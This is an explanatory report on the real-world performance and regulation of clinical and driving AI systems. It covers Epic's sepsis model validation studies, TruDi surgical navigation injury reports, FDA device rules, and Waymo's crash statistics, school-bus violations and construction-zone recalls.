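*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that later tests of the first version at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, and these are the hospitals that need it most.

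### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses 66 inputs, chosen from 900 candidates, in a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic replaced the billing labels with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients.

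Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last row of the table below is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
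| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case beginning within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all cases caught, counting those left out | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version of the sepsis alert is clearly better than the old one. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But a threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

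The excluded patients met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for such patients. Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. A hospital would still be wrong to read "60%" as the share of all its sepsis cases that the model will catch.

Part of the old labelling problem remains. Under Sepsis-3 as hospitals' computers apply it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, so the evaluation doesn't count untreated patients as sepsis cases. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can also make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant change.

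### Where the good scores come from

At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, Dutta and colleagues ran the retrained model on 198,494 encounters without showing clinicians its results, before deciding whether to use it. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients for each case caught.

The AUC of 0.89 is partly due to who was in the sample. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and almost none of those had sepsis. It is easy to score someone with a sprained ankle lower than someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected.

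The number of sepsis cases also depends on the definition. The same hospitals had 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the definition that US public health officials use for surveillance, and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality ratings. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across these definitions.

Tuttle and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston, where the model also ran silently. They first evaluated the model the usual way, once per patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

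They then evaluated the model as a ward nurse would experience it. At each hour of a patient's stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Some of this drop is specific to Tufts, which used Epic's general version without retraining. At the other hospitals, the AUC for individual predictions was mostly between 0.75 and 0.86. The Tufts method is also stricter, because it compares patients at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so under looser methods a model has a higher AUC if it simply gives new arrivals higher scores.

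One remedy for too many alerts is to mute them for a while after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting and found that an eight-hour pause substantially reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm would often silence the model during the hours when sepsis began. A hospital that wants to mute alerts should test the system with muting turned on, since muting can change how well it performs.

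None of these three studies measured whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Sepsis tools with stronger evidence

Wong and colleagues say that the reported performance of three other sepsis models, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, has generally been better than that of Epic's model. COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, has a built-in out-of-distribution detector that returns "indeterminate" instead of a score when a patient's data look too unlike the training data.

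Its developers, Boussina and colleagues, also compared patient outcomes before and after two emergency departments began using it, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024). Among some 6,200 patients with sepsis, deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%. Like the Prisma study, this was a before-and-after comparison and not a randomised trial, so it is good evidence, but not proof, that the model reduced deaths.

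In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines blood markers of infection with vital signs and other data from the patient's record to sort patients into four risk groups. Prenosis had to give the regulator its validation data before selling the tool, whereas Epic's model had reached hundreds of hospitals without Epic having to do so.

### TruDi before and after machine learning

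The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the head. A navigation system helps a surgeon avoid them by showing an instrument's position on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had sold its TruDi navigation system for about three years when it announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. According to the company, the machine-learning software identifies parts of the anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

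Reuters investigated what followed in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which ran in Tuoi Tre News. Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterward, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

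Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon had operated on them, in June 2022 and May 2023. One patient claims that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, ignored the surgeon's warning about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. The surgeon was also a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi.

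Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits, and the court has sealed some of the supporting material.

### Why the reports can't settle it

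Reports rose about ninefold, from fewer than three a year before the change (eight in about three years) to 25 a year after it (100 in about four years). Nobody has published the number of operations, so these figures don't show whether reports per operation also rose. If, hypothetically, surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 20,000 a year after it, reports would have gone from 1.3 per thousand operations to 1.25.

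The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of failures. The FDA says it sometimes gets several reports about one incident, reports often lack detail, and they can't be used on their own to assign blame. Many incidents probably go unreported. News of a lawsuit can prompt people to report problems they would previously have ignored.

Even a proven rise in the failure rate would not show that machine learning caused it. Acclarent's description of the learned software covers anatomy and path planning, while most of the injury reports concern the location of instruments. A navigation system can misplace an instrument without any machine learning being involved, for example when the scan is poorly matched to the patient's head on the operating table. The learned software might have made such errors more likely, made surgeons trust the display more, or had no effect. The maker could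 help identify the cause by publishing the number of operations for each software version and checking the system's records from each reported case. US carmakers share enough data for analysts to estimate the effect of emergency brakes without knowing how far each car had driven, but surgical navigation has no similar arrangement.

FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began in September 2023 and was classed in the middle of three grades of severity. The record lists a clearance number from 2019, two years before Acclarent announced the system's AI, so the recall alone is not evidence against the AI.

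At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use a machine-learning algorithm to screen out false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed one event. It blamed some of the others on the way data were displayed. The number of reports was evidently a bad guide to how often the device had failed, although the review was the company's own and Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

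Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may have nothing to do with AI, since these devices also have cables, batteries and screens that can fail.

### When software escapes device review

Epic could sell its model without FDA authorisation because US law leaves some clinical software outside the definition of a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

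1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

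A sepsis score can plausibly meet the first three criteria, but the fourth is harder. A doctor could in principle look at the weights of the first Epic model and see which inputs raised a patient's score. The second model combines 66 inputs through many trees, and no one can follow that at a bedside. The change made the model more accurate but weakened Epic's case for the exemption.

The FDA did not issue final guidance on the exemption until September 2022, four years after the model's release. That guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as a device because such software failed the third condition. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and now holds that the software fails the fourth condition instead, because a professional in a hurry may not be able to review the reasoning. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS)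 Software Guidance* (2026), the software is still treated as a device, and the FDA has not yet said which decisions count as time-critical. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that the FDA clearly treats as devices.

Under the FDA's guidance, an alert that tells staff to act on sepsis immediately should go through device review. But the guidance is not binding, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes, and it doesn't remove products from hospitals by itself. A vendor can also argue that its score only lists patients for someone to look at later.

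Other changes in January 2026 also loosened the rules, as part of a broader loosening of the rules on AI. Software that gives a single recommendation used to fail the third condition, because the FDA expected a choice of options. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against some of this software. The National Law Review contrasts this change with the FDA's defence of its stricter positions a year earlier. A day after revising the guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

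### Clearance by similarity

TruDi works with medical images, so it can't use the exemption. It reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The maker names a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent, meaning as safe and effective for the same intended use. This seldom requires a clinical trial. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the only one of the three routes that generally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

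The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

| Route | AI-enabled devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries and says it is not exhaustive. The list also excludes software that never went through review, including some very common products such as Epic's sepsis model, which Dutta and colleagues describe as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

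Similarity to a predicate device is a reasonable test for a new scalpel but works less well for a learned component, because the predicate may have no such component. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing older devices without AI. Two navigation systems can have the same purpose and screen while one relies on a network that fails on unusual anatomy, and comparing their specifications won't reveal that. Each newly cleared device can also serve as the predicate for the next, so small differences can add up to a large one that nobody has tested as a whole.

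Few of these devices have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device on the list in December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. This is a serious gap for software that influences whom doctors treat and when. It matters less for many other products. Software that removes noise from a scan, for example, needs a test of image quality, and a mortality trial would waste money.

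Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls in a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. The 43% is a share of recalls, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely any one device is to be recalled. A recall may also involve only a software update. Still, better testing before the sale might have found the faults that surfaced within months.

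The FDA has fewer people to do that testing. Its main group of AI scientists, who tried to "break" the models that companies submitted, had about 40 members in early 2025 and lost about 15 to layoffs and departures that year. Two former employees told Reuters some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, says the agency applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

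### Changes approved in advance

Both the exemption and 510(k) clearance cover a product as first sold. Makers have reason to change machine-learning software after that, since a locked model can't adapt to a new hospital. Since 2022, US law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

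Under the plan, the maker of a sepsis model might retrain it once a year on each hospital's records. The protocol would state how many patients the maker needs, which ones it must hold back for testing, and what results the new version must achieve before anyone uses it. If the new version fell short, the hospital would keep the old one. A change outside the plan, such as using the model on children, would need a new submission.

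This suits learned software well, and it is more disciplined than letting each hospital retrain and tune a model as it sees fit. But the protection depends on the tests in the plan. The model in the Mass General Brigham results would have met a requirement for an AUC of 0.85 across all patients, even though its AUC was only 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. Regulators would need to ask for results in the groups where the alert matters, measured before treatment has started and with any muting switched on.

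Generative AI will make such plans harder to write, because a test has to cover free text instead of a score. According to Mesko, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

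## Waymo's driverless taxis: city streets, then freeways

A passenger in a driverless taxi can do very little about its mistakes, unlike doctors and drivers, who can catch some of the errors of systems that assist them. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has run driverless taxis on city streets for years, and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In November 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways. A year later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into lanes closed for construction.

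### How the service works

The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Lidar works in the dark, which hampers cameras, and radar works through fog that weakens both, so the sensors are less likely to fail together than a set of cameras would be. Learned components use the data to recognise vehicles, people and other objects and to predict what the moving ones will do next. The software then chooses a path and a speed, and updates both many times a second.

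Waymo's system is at Level 4 on the SAE scale, so if something fails, the car must bring itself to a safe stop without a person taking over. The system is designed to drive only in certain places, on certain types of road and in certain weather, which together make up its operational design domain. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo can tighten these limits when the software proves inadequate. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software could slow down for standing water but still drive into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the recall (2026). No car had to go to a garage.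 Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it can update every car's software or stop its cars from using a type of road overnight.

When the software can't make sense of a scene, the car can send a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent supplies information while the car keeps steering and braking. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, is less comfortable with the word "autonomous". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes him calling the service "highly automated", with many people behind the scenes.

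In California, Waymo needs permission from two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may charge passengers. Under DMV rules approved in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy, with 50,000 miles required at each stage for light vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

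By the 3/*r* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only a crash rate above about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have roughly one injury crash every 265,000 miles. The mileage requirement can therefore identify a plainly unready system, but it can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver. To judge that, the DMV has to rely on the company's safety argument and the system's record after release.

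### More rides, more cities, faster roads

Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The article calculated that the same rate of growth would bring a million rides a week by early 2026. Growth was slower than that, and in November 2026 the company reported more than half a million.

Recall filings are a good record of the fleet's size because each must state how many vehicles it covers. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimated the fleet at 2,000. Later recall filings covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in May 2026 and 4,488 in November 2026.

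In late 2025 Waymo served San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to CBS News. For November 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas and attributes the number to the company, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives 15 metropolitan areas without a source. The company's count is safer to use.

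In November 2025, the DMV approved Waymo to operate in a much larger part of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle called the Ojai, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The CPUC (2026) approved the matching passenger safety plan on August 14, 2026. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* lists Detroit among the cities Waymo planned to enter. None of the five cities in Waymo's published crash record gets much snow, so that record provides little evidence of how safely its taxis would drive in a Detroit winter.

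Waymo began offering freeway rides in three areas in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. A year later it offered them in five: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, which makes much of the driving easier, but errors there are more dangerous. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. Stopping is also a riskier fallback on a freeway.

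### The crash record on city streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The last two columns below are approximate counts derived from Waymo's figures.

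| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 | 1,020 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 440 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, so chance could have changed it considerably. The data are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a remarkable result.

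The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404) and 93% fewer with pedestrians (7 rather than 93). It had only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes (88 rather than 169), and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. In many of them, somebody probably ran into the back of a Waymo, which the software can do less to prevent.

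### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo must report to NHTSA any contact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does, whereas most human crashes enter the records only if the police write a report. To make the two comparable, Waymo's researchers do the following:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
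2. They count vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's figure is a rate per Waymo car, so the human figure has to be a rate per car too. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the wrong unit would nearly halve the human rate.
3. They raise the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these never reach the police. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
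4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest to dispute, because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Removing it would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Empty cars could also bias the result, because a Waymo on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure. But its airbags fire whether or not it has passengers, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on when people take taxis.

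Choosing which human drivers to compare Waymo with is a harder problem. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people in old cars, which is right for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced average driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want a comparison with sober professional drivers, but Waymo says there is no public data on their crash rate.

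The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Claims data don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

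A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a more independent comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, probably because many of these crashes injured nobody and Waymo's advantage is greatest in severe crashes. IIHS president David Harkey said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

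### Old miles and new software

Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a record built up over years may not describe its current cars. Waymo pools data from all its versions, and replies that safety researchers often pool data from different systems, as the PARTS study of emergency braking did across carmakers. But PARTS estimated the average benefit of a technology, while a regulator deciding on Waymo's next release needs to know how safe that release is. Waymo accepts this distinction and says it evaluates each release through its safety case.

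The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85% at 56.7 million miles, 92% in an update from Waymo at about 170 million, 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million. This trend offers some reassurance, because the totals are cumulative and the figure should have fallen if recent software had been much worse. But an average over many versions can't show that one release has introduced a rare fault, as happened in 2025 with the way Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

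### How many deaths to expect

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* uses a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths (2.713 × 1.09) over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven, and the chance of no deaths would be e^(−2.96), or 5.2%. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles required for the paper's demonstration of safety, but the demonstration also requires that there be no deaths over that distance.

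Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crashes are included in the about three crashes in the table above. For each possible number of deaths, the table below shows the highest death rate consistent with that number at 95% confidence.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles |
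|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

With even one death, the mileage would be compatible with a death rate anywhere from far below the human rate to 60% above it.

The national rate is a rough guide because it mixes rural highways, freeways and city streets, which is why Waymo advises against using national averages. If human drivers on Waymo's streets caused deaths at half the national rate, they would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over the same distance, with a 23% chance of causing none. Waymo would then need to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show the same thing.

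Measuring Waymo's death rate would take far longer than setting an upper limit on it. The uncertainty in a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96/√*k* of the total, so an estimate within 20% of the true rate needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock also give. A fleet driving four million miles a week, Waymo's pace at the time of its 170-million-mile update, would need 42 years to drive that far.

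One shortcut is to estimate deaths from serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and three deaths over these miles, or roughly one death for every 20 serious crashes. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its three serious crashes would imply about 0.15 deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

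This makes it likely that Waymo causes fewer deaths per mile than people do on city streets. But the extrapolation assumes that a driverless car's worst errors are like a human driver's, but less frequent. A car that rarely crashes but sometimes drives at speed towards road workers would have a different ratio of deaths to injuries.

### School buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until its stop arm retracts. Waymo's cars could do this, but they were also designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the way.

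The priority-vehicle feature had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. The fault came from combining it with the new predictions, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had corrected software by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. BGR reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes in a letter. When Waymo agreed to a formal recall in December, it said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

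The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

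In this case the software correctly stopped the car, but a single mistaken answer from a remote agent was enough to send it past a loading bus. Remote assistance works well as a fallback when the car is stuck and needs someone to interpret an odd scene. It would be safer, though, if an agent's answer could keep a car stopped but not release it while the car's sensors might still be detecting a stop arm. Cars would then occasionally be delayed behind a parked bus.

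On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported violations happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. More violations could be expected after the fix because that period lasted nearly a year and the fleet was growing, while only eight weeks passed between the first violation and the fix. Comparing the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the fix would show whether it helped, and Waymo can count both the violations and the encounters.

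On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. NHTSA (2026) says the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating. Blame is hard to assign because a human driver might also have hit the child, or might have slowed down more on seeing a crossing guard, children and double-parked cars.

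### Construction zones in spring 2026

Freeway construction changes the road faster than maps can be updated. Workers close lanes for a few hours, often at night, and mark the closure with signs and cones. A driverless car has to recognise the signs and cones and follow them instead of the lanes in its map.

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. The closures had been planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have kept its cars away without improving their vision. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better procedures for learning about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding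 other hazards, or both.

Waymo stopped freeway trips again and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote assistance better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It installed the update between June 16 and June 29.

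The recall filing says that Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, while Sataua says that the company brought rides back gradually from late July. Both may be right if the cars drove without passengers at first.

These incidents came in groups because every car runs the same software. If one Waymo handles a closure wrongly, the next is likely to make the same mistake until someone intervenes, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones will probably be followed by one who reads it correctly. The shared software also means that a successful fix reaches the whole fleet within two weeks.

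### California's restriction in November 2026

Waymos were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Sataua dates this to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported on November 17 that it had happened the previous week, which fits better with the three incidents on November 9.

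In the next incident, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

On November 11 the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on the state's freeways. It found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The order did not affect Waymo's service on city streets. In 2023 the DMV had taken more drastic action against a competitor, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

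Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including those outside California's authority. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, as Waymo pointed out, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even with no collisions in eleven entries into closed lanes, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. Waymo's excellent crash record doesn't contradict the DMV's finding either, because it excludes freeways, and crash statistics don't include cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anyone. The DMV was right to treat repeated near misses as evidence, because waiting for the problem to appear in crash data would have meant waiting until a worker was hit.

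Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed with NHTSA on November 19. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on November 6, before filing the recall.

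The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no software remedy for it on November 30. As an interim solution, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, much as it tightened weather limits to deal with floods. This works because the limit doesn't depend on the component that misread the freeway cones.

According to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), California will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV's public conditions don't include a numerical threshold, and choosing one would be difficult. Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to November 9. To show at 95% confidence that a new version had cut that rate tenfold, it would need about 110 days without an incident at the same level of service, and longer still because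 the incidents come in clusters. Waymo could collect much of this evidence with specialists behind the wheel if it counted every time one of them had to steer the car away from the cones.

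## Cruise: expansion, one crash and the end of a robotaxi service

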